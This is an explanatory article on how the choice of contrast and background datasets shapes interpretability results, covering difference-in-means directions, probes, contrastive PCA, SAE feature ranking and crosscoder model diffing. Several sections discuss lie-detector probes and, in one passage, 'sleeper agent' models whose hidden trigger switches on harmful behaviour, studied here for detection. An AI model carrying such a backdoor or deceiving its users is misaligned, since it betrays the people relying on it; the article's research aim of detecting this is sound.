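# How the choice of contrast dataset shapes what interpretability methods find

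## What a contrast dataset is and why results depend on it

A contrast dataset, or contrast set, is a collection of examples, some of which have a property that a researcher wants to study and the rest of which lack it. Interpretability researchers use contrast sets to find where a language model represents the property. They run both groups of examples through the model, record the numbers it computes along the way, and look for differences between the groups. To find where a model represents deception, for instance, they might compare its internal state on deceptive answers with its internal state on honest ones.

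The method takes little compute and often works well, but it picks up everything that differs on average between the two parts of the dataset, and the property under study is usually only one of those differences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an example from image editing. When most of the old people in the prompts used to compute an "age" direction are men, moving an image along that direction changes the person's gender as well as their age.

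### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers use a direction, which is a vector in the same space, to represent a property, assuming that activations lie further along it when the property is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

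A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction too. Steering changes what the model writes by adding a direction to its activations as it writes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from unlabeled activations. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its strength on each token. Researchers often still use a contrast set to decide which feature stands for deception, by checking which ones are stronger on deceptive text than on honest text.

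The examples that have the property form the target set (also called the foreground in genomics), and the examples they are compared with form the background set. The simplest way to get a direction from the two sets is to take the difference in means. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard recipe, which is to average the activations over each set and subtract the background average from the target average.

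Real text varies in many ways that the researcher isn't studying, such as topic, length and format. Each of these nuisance factors becomes a confound when its distribution differs between the target set and the background set.

### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose that every factor in the data, deception and topic and sentence length alike, shifts the activation by its own fixed vector whenever it is present. Call the vector for factor *k* vₖ. Let pₖ be the share of target examples in which the factor occurs, and qₖ its share of the background examples. The average target activation is then some common baseline plus the sum of all the pₖvₖ, and the average background activation is the same baseline plus the sum of all the qₖvₖ. Subtract, and the baseline drops out:

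difference in means = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) vₖ

The property under study occurs in every target example and in no background example, so it enters the difference in mean activations with weight 1. A nuisance factor that is equally common in both sets cancels, however strongly it affects the activations. Any other factor remains, weighted by the difference in its frequency between the two sets. If its vector is long, even a modest imbalance can outweigh the property. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

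The formula assumes that activations are sums of separate contributions, which is an approximation. For example, role-play might change how deception is represented, and the sum would then need an extra term for the combination of the two, with its own frequency in each dataset. The basic problem doesn't depend on this approximation, because the difference between average activations can reflect any difference between the datasets. The additive assumption only lets us split that difference into separate terms.

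In a simplified example, activations depend on only two factors, deception and role-play. Deception shifts them by 1 along an axis *d*, and role-play shifts them by 3 along an axis *r* at right angles to *d*. Someone collects deceptive examples mostly by asking the model to play con artists and spies, so 90% of the deceptive examples involve role-play, compared with 10% of the honest ones. Subtracting the mean honest activation from the mean deceptive activation gives a "deception direction" of *d* + (0.9 − 0.1) × 3*r* = *d* + 2.4*r*. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine of this direction with *d* is 1/√(1 + 2.4²), or 0.38, while its cosine with *r* is 0.92.

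| Role-play among deceptive examples | Role-play among honest examples | Difference in means | Cosine with *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | *d* + 2.4*r* | 0.38 |
| 60% | 40% | *d* + 0.6*r* | 0.86 |
| 50% | 50% | *d* | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | *d* − 2.4*r* | 0.38 |

Two teams could label their examples correctly, use the same model and formula, and still get "deception directions" whose cosine with each other is −0.70, as a comparison of the top and bottom rows shows.

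The top row's vector can be used as a lie detector that scores each activation by its projection on *d* + 2.4*r*. A plain lie scores 1, while an honest answer in character scores 7.2. On the team's own data, the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, is still 0.99 if one ignores noise. When the shares of role-play are swapped between deceptive and honest examples, the AUROC falls to 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from chance.

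Using SAE features does not automatically avoid this problem. Suppose a dictionary were perfect, with one clean feature for deception and another for role-play. If a researcher ranked features by how much their average strength differed between the two sides of the contrast dataset, role-play would still come first, with a difference of 2.4 compared with 1 for deception.

### The same thing in real models

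Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound into steering data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed steering vectors by subtracting the average over all concept classes from the average for the target concept. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that this component caused the drop. This is a toy experiment with a heavy skew, but a hastily assembled dataset could plausibly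 have 90% of its examples from one source.

Role-play is a confound in a dataset from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). They had three models answer factual questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most of the eight earlier probes they tried separated the true answers from the false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers and none of the true ones came with a character prompt, so a probe could get the label right by detecting the prompt.

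The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. The score of one probe, trained on data contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, dropped from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. Two probes barely changed, and both had been trained on data in which true and false answers followed the same kind of prompt. The prompt may not be the only cause of the drops, because under a flat-earther prompt the true answer is also less likely than the false one and disobeys the instruction.

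A trained probe has one advantage over a plain difference in means. If 10% of the honest examples are role-play, relying on role-play makes the probe less accurate on those exceptions, so training moves it partway back towards *d*. The advantage disappears when there are no exceptions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this case perfect aliasing, where two labels agree on every example in the fitting data, so the data cannot show which one the probe measures.

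Jayabahu's demonstration uses a small game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are identical. Jayabahu fitted probes to the true bit on those conversations alone, then tested them on conversations with rivals, where the model lied every time. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.006. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not stopped representing the truth. This second set of probes also had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come only from separating the true bit from the prescribed answer.

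### Stability, meaning and use

Disputes about whether a direction is "real" tend to run together three questions, and a direction can pass on one and fail on another.

One question is whether the direction is stable, meaning that a fresh sample or a slightly different dataset would give nearly the same vector. Fresh samples from the same source often do, given enough data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from 10 to 100 samples with a reference vector from 500, and finds that they converge fastest on datasets whose individual differences point the same way. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies the direction of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from random ones. It proves that, with the concept examples fixed, the direction's variability shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is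 the number of random examples.

Changing the source of the pairs is a harsher test. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) builds two vectors, each from a pool of 80 question pairs, by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. The labels are the same in both pools, but the pools differ, roughly, in whether the model gave more probability to the correct answer or to the wrong one. The resulting vectors point in opposing directions in a two-dimensional projection, though the opposition may be less stark in the full space.

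A direction's stability across samples is not evidence that it tracks the property it is named after. In the worked example, the vector *d* + 2.4*r* would recur in sample after sample. Accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that concept probes often classify well while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept, even when the two classes are equal in size.

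The remaining question is whether the model's output depends on the direction. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can show that information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. Steering tests this more directly because it changes the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering has no effect for some concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. Such a null result doesn't prove that the output is independent of the concept, since the model may represent the concept in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

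A strong steering effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents what its label says. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied small models that could recognise when one statement follows from another but almost never noticed a contradiction. They subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes. Applying the resulting vector only to the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%, but applying it to problems that Llama-3.2-1B already handled lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. Success on a contradiction problem had almost always coincided with outputting the word "contradiction", so the vector changed the model's answers by promoting that word, not by improving its reasoning.

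### Different from what?

Dependence on the background set is not an error, because a difference is always measured relative to something, and the researcher chooses that reference. If a researcher compares lies with honest, true statements, the two sets differ in both falsehood and the intent to mislead, so the difference in means contains both. If the comparison is with honest mistakes instead, falsehood is equally common in both sets and cancels, which leaves the intent. Which vector should be called the deception direction depends on what the direction is for. The choice of background set also shapes the results of methods that compare spread instead of averages, such as contrastive PCA, which looks for directions with high variance in the target set and low variance in the background set.

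The choice of contrast dataset is sometimes hard to notice. Venhoff and colleagues wanted a direction for backtracking, where a model abandons its line of reasoning and tries another. As the background they used their full dataset of reasoning on 500 tasks, a common choice when matched examples are not available. Their vector therefore represents how backtracking differs from the other things the model does while solving such problems. With casual conversation as the background, the vector could also have captured much that is common to reasoning in general. Labelling the examples involves a choice too. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant would say, but someone who regards acting in character as honest would put the same answers in the honest set. Either labelling is defensible, but it is a mistake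 to compare deceptive role-play with plain honesty and label the result "deception", because the two sets also differ in whether the model is playing a role.

Genomics researchers met this problem first because their experiments have the same form. *Practical impacts of genomic data "cleaning" on biological discovery* explains that microarrays and sequencing machines measure tens of thousands of genes at once, and researchers compare two groups of people or tissues to find the genes that differ. With so many measurements, any other difference between the groups is likely to show up too, including batch effects, which come from when, where or how a laboratory processed the samples. According to *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, batch can confound the comparison and create false differences if the groups are unevenly spread across batches. *Adjusting for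 Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a comparison of gene expression in two ethnic groups. Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most of the European measurements were made two years before the Asian ones. This near-total overlap of year and ethnicity was probably why more than 4,000 genes had appeared to differ in the original study.

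## Computing a contrast: mean differences, contrastive PCA and feature ranking

Contrastive methods use only summary statistics of the background set. Difference in means uses the average activation, contrastive PCA uses the covariance of the activations, and a ranking of SAE features uses one or two numbers per feature. Two methods can therefore give different results on the same contrast set. A new background changes a method's result only if it changes the statistics that method uses.

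### Averages: difference in means and probes

A difference in means can detect a property even when the contrast is crude. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful behaviour. They asked such a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted its average activation after the answer "no" from its average after "yes". The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the resulting direction distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of over 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and normal activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the direction may be useful for monitoring, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it represents danger.

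The vector's meaning depends on which texts go into the background average. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts by contrasting stories that express each concept with stories that express its antagonist. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses neutral text as the background instead. Using the antagonist as the background would subtract the model's representation of cowardice from a courage vector, while using neutral text would not.

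The effect of the contrast is easiest to see when each set contains a single prompt. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) takes the activations for "The hot dog was", subtracts those for "The cold dog was", and translates the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. From layer 8 on, this gives food words such as "fried" and "crispy". At intermediate layers, translating either prompt's activations alone gives mostly common function words, because signals shared by both prompts dominate. The paper stresses that each result is specific to its pair of prompts. If the second prompt had been about a hot pie instead of a cold dog, much of the food vocabulary would presumably have cancelled out.

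A linear probe uses the same labels as the difference in means, but it is also sensitive to the spread within each set. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the probe is a logistic classifier fitted to the same activations, with its weights rescaled to length 1. Training pushes the weights towards whatever separates the two sets best. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair, the best linear separator has weights

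Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which the examples vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the property shifts activations along (1, 0), while formality, which is equally common in both sets, varies widely along the diagonal (1, 1). Formality cancels out of the difference in means, which is therefore (1, 0). A probe would learn a direction close to (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the formality axis, so formality would barely affect its score. Both directions are valid, although the cosine between them is only about 0.71.

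Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw a general distinction between the directions used for detection and steering. Detection uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, while steering uses the direction along which an activation would have to move for the model to treat the property as reversed. These directions can differ whenever another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the property's, so a probe's weights are not necessarily a good steering vector.

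*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes another method for paired data alongside the difference in means. Researchers subtract within each pair, centre the differences on their average, and find the direction along which they vary most. If every subtraction runs from target to background, centring removes the average difference, which is what the difference in means keeps, so researchers need to shuffle the order within pairs first. The sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary until they set it using labelled examples. The paper mentions reports that the difference in means often recovers better directions.

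Schouten and Bloem show that the variance-based method can rank the wrong direction first. They used pairs of sentences, one affirming a claim and the other denying it, without labels for which was true. They read activations from Llama-2-7b at the final full stop. On statements about which country a city is in, the top direction of variation classified truth with 51% accuracy, while the second reached 97%. The model represented truth clearly, but something else varied more between the paired sentences.

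### Spread: contrastive PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. In *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a second dataset marks some of that variation as uninteresting. The procedure is short:

1. Centre the target set and the background set, each on its own average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of each, T for the target and B for the background.
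3. Choose a contrast strength α and form the matrix T − αB.
4. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually two of them.

The variance of the target set along a unit vector *v* is *v*ᵀT*v*, and likewise for the background. The leading eigenvector is therefore the direction that maximises

*v*ᵀT*v* − α *v*ᵀB*v*

which is target variance minus α times background variance.

The centring in step 1 removes the difference in means. A property that every target example has to the same degree shifts the target average but adds no variance, so contrastive PCA cannot find it. The method suits questions about subgroups, where the target examples vary in a way the researcher has no labels for. Difference in means can miss these subgroups, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

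Biology has examples of patterns that appear only in the spread of the data. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, compared gene expression in pancreatic cells from people with type II diabetes and from healthy controls. Linear discriminant analysis, which relies on differences between averages, could not separate the groups. A contrast of covariances split the diabetic patients' cells into two clusters, which may correspond to different forms of the disease. Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-context principal component analysis*, extend PCA to many datasets at once and report an axis along which the variability of tumour cells, but not their mean, is associated with the progression of lung cancer. For steering, Xenos and colleagues use covariances to filter a difference between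 averages.

The choice of background can change which axis contrastive PCA selects, even when the target data stay the same. Suppose the target data have variances of 10, 4 and 1 along three uncorrelated axes. Plain PCA selects axis 1. If the background variances are 9, 1 and 1, the contrastive scores are 10 − 9α, 4 − α and 1 − α. Axis 2 then overtakes axis 1 once α exceeds 0.75, because most of the target's variation along axis 1 is also present in the background. If the background variances are instead 2, 4 and 1, the scores at α = 1 are 8, 0 and 0, so axis 1 ranks first.

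### Digits on grass and mouse proteins

In the standard demonstration of contrastive PCA, Abid, Zhang and colleagues laid handwritten 0s and 1s over photographs of grass to make 5,000 target images of 28 by 28 pixels. The two leading directions from plain PCA mostly captured the grass and left the digits mixed together. Contrastive PCA, with other photographs of grass as the background dataset and α = 2, separated the images into two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of the sky or bikes worked about as well as grass, since the method uses only how pixels vary together.

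Li, Yang and Li (2026), in *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, measured results on a similar test that used photographs of flowers as backgrounds. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when clusters match the true groups and about 0 when they match no better than chance. Contrastive PCA scored 0.857 with two digits and 0.374 with all ten. This is an easy test because the researchers made each target image by adding a digit to a background image, so the background set contains everything that needs removing and nothing that needs keeping.

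A study of mouse proteins is closer to a real use. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of these methods by Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the study's target set as 270 samples from mice that received shock therapy, some with Down syndrome and some without. The background set has 135 samples from control mice that received no shocks and did not have the syndrome. Each sample measures 77 proteins. Plain PCA mixed the two kinds of shocked mice, possibly because age and sex dominated the variation. Without using labels for the syndrome, contrastive PCA produced one group without it and another made up mostly of mice that had it.

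The separation looks clearer in the published scatterplots than in later scores. Li and colleagues measured an adjusted Rand index of 0.006 for plain PCA and 0.176 for contrastive PCA, against 0.789 for their own method, which represents the data as a sum of non-negative parts. Part of the mismatch between plots and scores may come from the clustering step, since two groups can be visibly separate without forming the compact clusters that the algorithm detects.

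The control group also mattered because it contained no mice with Down syndrome, so contrastive PCA treated differences due to the syndrome as specific to the target data. If the controls had included the same mix of mice as the target group, the method would have penalised any effects of the syndrome that don't depend on the shocks. The experiment would then have been a narrower test of how the two kinds of mice respond to shock.

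Contrastive PCA can also remove unwanted variation from language model activations. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how much nuisance variation remains in the directions that different methods find in a LLaMA model. Plain PCA leaves 0.97 at layer 16 and 0.56 at layer 4, while contrastive PCA leaves 0.015 and 0.068. The paper's own method, which explicitly compares changes that preserve meaning with changes that alter it, leaves less than 0.01 at every layer reported.

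Removing shared variation still doesn't guarantee that the leading direction is the intended one. Schouten and Bloem built a related method that compares the covariance of pair differences with the covariance of individual activations. They applied it to COPA, a dataset in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, to look for a truth direction. The leading direction tracked sentiment, because the two options often differed in sentiment as well as correctness. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The problem was partly detectable from the eigenvalues, because two stood out where a clean contrast would have produced one.

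### Choosing alpha

At α = 0, the method is plain PCA on the target set. As α grows, the method penalizes background variance more heavily. In the limit, it excludes every direction in which the background varies at all and runs PCA on the target data in the remaining directions. If the background varies in every direction, the method instead selects the direction with the least background variance, however little the target varies there.

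In a language model, a very large α can also mislead contrastive PCA because the background set may have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the background set has 500 examples. After centring, 500 points can span at most 499 dimensions, so the measured background variance is exactly zero in at least 3,597 others. With a very large α, the method chooses directions from that zero-variance space and may select some that a bigger background set would have ruled out.

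Abid, Zhang and colleagues automate the search for useful values of α between the extremes. Their procedure runs contrastive PCA with 40 values, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 1,000, and keeps the leading directions for each. It measures how similar any two results are by multiplying the cosines of the angles between their subspaces. It then groups similar results and returns the most central value of α from each group. The analyst then looks at a few scatterplots and picks one. In the later journal version, *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they caution that the method gives no measure of statistical significance, so any pattern needs separate validation.

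Choosing α by eye is risky, as de Oliveira and colleagues show with photographs of faces. Their target set contained happy and angry faces, and their background contained neutral faces of the same people. The automatic procedure returned two values of α. At α = 0.2, the data formed two clean clusters, which turned out to represent skin colour, although skin colour should vary equally in both sets. At α = 1.7, the clusters were less tidy but revealed the expressions. An analyst without labels could easily have chosen the skin-colour plot because its clusters were cleaner.

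The procedure also depends on how many directions the analyst requests. De Oliveira and colleagues searched recordings of rat neurons for "replay", in which cells repeat activity patterns from a task after the task ends. When they requested all 48 directions, none of the suggested α values they show revealed a clear trace of the task, but when they requested two, one suggested value, about 1.4, did.

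Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, point out that the meaning of α depends on whether the software averages over examples or sums them. With 270 target samples and 135 background samples, α = 1 in the averaged version corresponds to α = 2 in the summed one. They also derive an upper limit on α below which the leading eigenvalues stay positive. The three-axis example shows why this limit is useful. With the background (2, 4, 1), every score is negative once α passes 5, and once α passes 9 the method switches to axis 3, where target and background have the same variance. The software still returns a direction, but that direction no longer represents anything enriched in the target.

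### Absolute or relative variance

Contrastive PCA compares variances by subtraction, which favours axes where both variances are large. Generalized contrastive PCA, from de Oliveira and colleagues, divides the difference by the total:

*v*ᵀ(T − B)*v* / *v*ᵀ(T + B)*v*

The score runs from −1, when only the background varies along *v*, to 1, when only the target does. The method has no α to choose. Swapping the two sets flips the sign of every score but leaves the directions unchanged, so the method suits comparisons in which neither condition is the baseline.

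The three-axis target, with variances (10, 4, 1), gives these results:

| Background variances | T − B on axes 1, 2, 3 | Contrastive PCA at α = 1 | (T − B)/(T + B) on axes 1, 2, 3 | Generalized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1) | 1, 3, 0 | axis 2 | 0.05, 0.60, 0 | axis 2 |
| (2, 4, 1) | 8, 0, 0 | axis 1 | 0.67, 0, 0 | axis 1 |
| (9, 4, 0.2) | 1, 0, 0.8 | axis 1 | 0.05, 0, 0.67 | axis 3 |

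In the last row, the target varies 11% more than the background along axis 1 and five times as much along axis 3. Subtraction still favours axis 1 because the variances along it are larger. Raising α from 1 to 1.03 is enough to make contrastive PCA switch to axis 3 as well.

Sampling error is a good reason to distrust the subtraction. With 200 normally distributed examples in each set, an estimated variance is typically off by about 10%. The gap on axis 1 is then 1, give or take 1.3, which could easily be noise, while the gap on axis 3 is 0.8, give or take 0.1. De Oliveira and colleagues say contrastive PCA needs α because of this sampling error. In their simulations, the real differences lay along low-variance axes, and sampling error on the high-variance axes hid them. Setting α to 2 happened to cancel the error in one simulation. In another, 2.6 worked while 2.2 and 3.0 failed, and nothing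 in the data showed which value was right.

Whether low-variance directions are worth this attention depends on the data, but there is some evidence that they are in language models. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) finds that activations tend to represent concepts along low-variance directions, away from the few that account for most of the variance. Subtraction would tend to overlook such concepts. Division, however, gives unstable scores where both sets have almost no variance. The software excludes directions with zero variance, but a researcher with fewer examples than dimensions will still have many poorly measured directions.

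Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, objected that the method was less new than it appeared. The original algorithm takes the matrix square root M of T + B and finds the eigenvectors *u* of M⁻¹(T − B)M⁻¹. Substituting *u* = M*x* and multiplying by M gives

(T − B)*x* = λ(T + B)*x*

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard numerical libraries can solve. Woller and colleagues note that discriminative PCA, a 2018 method, had already used the same mathematics to avoid choosing α.

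De Oliveira and colleagues' toolbox also includes versions that maximise T/B and (T − B)/B. Like (T − B)/(T + B), each of these scores increases with the ratio of target to background variance. All three therefore give the same directions in the same order, provided both sets vary in every direction and the user adds no constraints such as orthogonality.

Woller and colleagues also argued that the method is supervised, because a researcher who sorts data into two sets has in effect labelled it. In their reply, *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"* (de Oliveira and Sjulson, 2025), the method's developers accepted the mathematical equivalence but rejected the term "supervised". In their view, a supervised method learns from examples of the output it should produce, whereas here the labels only define the two datasets and the method outputs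 something other than those labels. They placed the method between supervised and unsupervised. That seems a fair description of the algorithm, but Woller and colleagues' argument matters more for interpreting the results. The method can find a pattern that nobody labelled, but how the researcher sorts the data determines which patterns count as different, so "unsupervised" should not suggest that the researcher had no influence on the result.

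Other methods make their assumptions explicit in a statistical model. In the contrastive latent variable model that Hawke and colleagues review, a target example is S*z* + W*t* plus noise and a background example is S*z* plus noise, leaving aside the means. The factors *z* occur in both datasets, while the factors *t* occur only in the target. The covariances are then SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I for the target and SSᵀ + σ²I for the background, where σ² is the noise variance. Subtracting the background covariance from the target covariance leaves WWᵀ, so contrastive PCA with α = 1 would isolate the target-only variation exactly if the model held and data were unlimited. The model has no term for structure that occurs only in the background, but statistical tests can check a candidate background for such structure.

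### Ranking SAE features

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, notes that the contrast set affects only which SAE features are selected. For instance, researchers looking for reasoning features can rank every feature in the dictionary by how differently it activates on reasoning text and on other text.

The simplest ranking uses firing rates, meaning how often a feature is active:

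firing-rate difference = share of target examples with the feature active − share of background examples with it active

This ignores how strongly a feature fires. Cohen's *d* uses the average strength and divides by the typical spread:

*d* = (mean on target − mean on background) / √((s²(target) + s²) / 2)

where s² is the variance of the feature's strength within each set. A feature scores highly if the gap between the sets is large compared with the variation inside them.

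Ranking features by difference in firing rate can give a different order from ranking them by Cohen's *d*. Suppose feature P fires on 60% of deceptive answers and 40% of honest ones, feature Q fires on 10% and 0%, and both have a strength of 1 whenever they fire. P has the larger difference in firing rate, at 20 percentage points to Q's 10, but Q has the larger *d*, at 0.47 to P's 0.41, because it never fires on the honest answers. If adding fiction to the honest set makes Q fire on 5% of it and leaves P at 40%, Q's *d* falls to 0.19 and P ranks higher on both measures, even though the model, the dictionary and the deceptive answers are unchanged.

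Counting by token instead of by example also affects the ranking, since long texts then carry more weight. Ranking many features creates a multiple-comparisons problem, as it does in genomics when thousands of genes are tested at once. With 100 examples in each set, chance alone typically gives a feature a *d* of about 0.14 in either direction. Among 16,000 unrelated features, the highest *d* would be expected to exceed 0.5 if feature strengths were roughly normal and independent. Those of real SAE features are neither, so shuffling the labels and repeating the ranking gives a better estimate of what chance can produce. The ranking also compares only the features in the dictionary, so one will come first even if none represents deception.

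### Comparing two models

Researchers also contrast two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning. They run both on the same text and subtract the earlier model's activation *a* from the later model's activation *b* at each token, which gives Δ = *b* − *a*. The earlier model serves as the background set, so the difference shows only what has changed since that version. The choice of text also affects the result, because a change can appear only on text that elicits it. For example, fine-tuning that altered a model's medical advice might barely change its activations on computer code.

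A crosscoder looks for such changes feature by feature. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models, in which each entry has a single strength but two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

R = ‖*d*(base)‖ / (‖*d*(base)‖ + ‖*d*(fine-tuned)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning introduced it. The two models don't have to be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from the Llama and Qwen families on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, half from web pages and half from chat logs, so it measures how the models differ on that mixture.

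Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because only a limited number of features can be active at once, and training favours common features that help rebuild both models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) therefore suggests modelling the change in activations (Δ) directly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did so by adding a penalty for failing to predict Δ and reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share. They also sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. These answers made up about a tenth of the training text and helped bring out differences in behaviour without requiring the fine-tuning data. Across ten fine-tuned models, the method found features that changed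 the trained behaviour when used for steering, where earlier crosscoders failed.

Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They also describe a way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text. Researchers train an SAE on the original model, then continue training it in three stages: on the original model with the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. Features that appear only in the last stage are the best candidates for features that fine-tuning introduced.

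## Choosing the background dataset

Abid and colleagues advise choosing a background dataset for contrastive PCA that contains the structure the researcher wants to remove from the target set. To find subtypes of a cancer, for example, they would compare patients with healthy people of similar demographics. The healthy people vary in sex and ethnicity, as the patients do, but have no cancer subtypes, so the comparison removes the demographic variation and leaves the subtypes.

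Several other backgrounds fit the rule. Measurements taken before a treatment contain the same noise as those taken afterwards, but not the variation that the treatment causes. A uniform group can serve as the background for a mixed one, because individuals vary within both, but only the mixed group has differences between populations. One mixed group can serve as the background for another if the aim is to remove batch effects. Recordings that contain only noise can serve as the background for measurements in which noise hides a signal. Comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning follows the same logic as the treatment example.

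### How close the match has to be

The background dataset doesn't have to match the background in the target data exactly. In the test with handwritten digits, images of bikes or sky could replace images of grass because, as Abid and colleagues explain, the covariances were similar enough. This similarity makes sense because in almost any photograph, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness and much of the variation comes from large patches of light and dark.

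Random static would not have worked as the background, because contrastive PCA would have returned the same directions as plain PCA, which left the digits mixed together. If every pixel varies independently with the same variance σ², the background covariance is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. For every value of α, subtracting ασ²I from the target covariance lowers each eigenvalue by ασ² and does not change the eigenvectors.

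This tolerance also doesn't carry over to the difference in means. Contrastive PCA centres each dataset first, so it isn't affected if the sky photographs are brighter on average than the grass. A difference in means would include that gap in brightness.

With text, it is harder to guess which datasets can stand in for each other. Activations on chat logs may vary a lot depending on whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Web pages have no such turns, so a background of web pages could not remove that variation. A researcher can check this before running the contrast by finding the directions along which the target set varies most and measuring the candidate background's variance along each. If the background barely varies along a direction that clearly represents formatting, contrasting against it won't remove formatting.

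### Too generic or too close

A background that is too generic leaves nuisance factors in the result. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation on web pages from the average on deceptive chatbot answers. The answers are all deceptive, but they are also all part of a chat, written in an assistant's voice and addressed to a user. Few web pages have any of these properties, so each one enters the difference with a weight close to 1, the same weight as deception.

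The opposite error is to match the background so closely that it also contains the property. If a share *q* of the background examples has the property, its weight in the difference in means falls from 1 to 1 − *q*, while the other differences between the sets stay the same. Suppose the property shifts activations by 1, and a leftover imbalance in a nuisance factor contributes 0.3 at right angles to it. If none of the background has the property, the difference in means has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the property's direction. If 80% of the background has it, the cosine similarity drops to 0.55, because the property now contributes only 0.2, less than the imbalance.

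Contrastive PCA can lose the property at much lower levels of contamination. If half the target examples have a property that shifts activations by 1, the property adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the target variance. If a tenth of the background examples also have it, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the background variance. At α = 1, the property's score falls from 0.25 to 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the score is negative once α passes 2.8.

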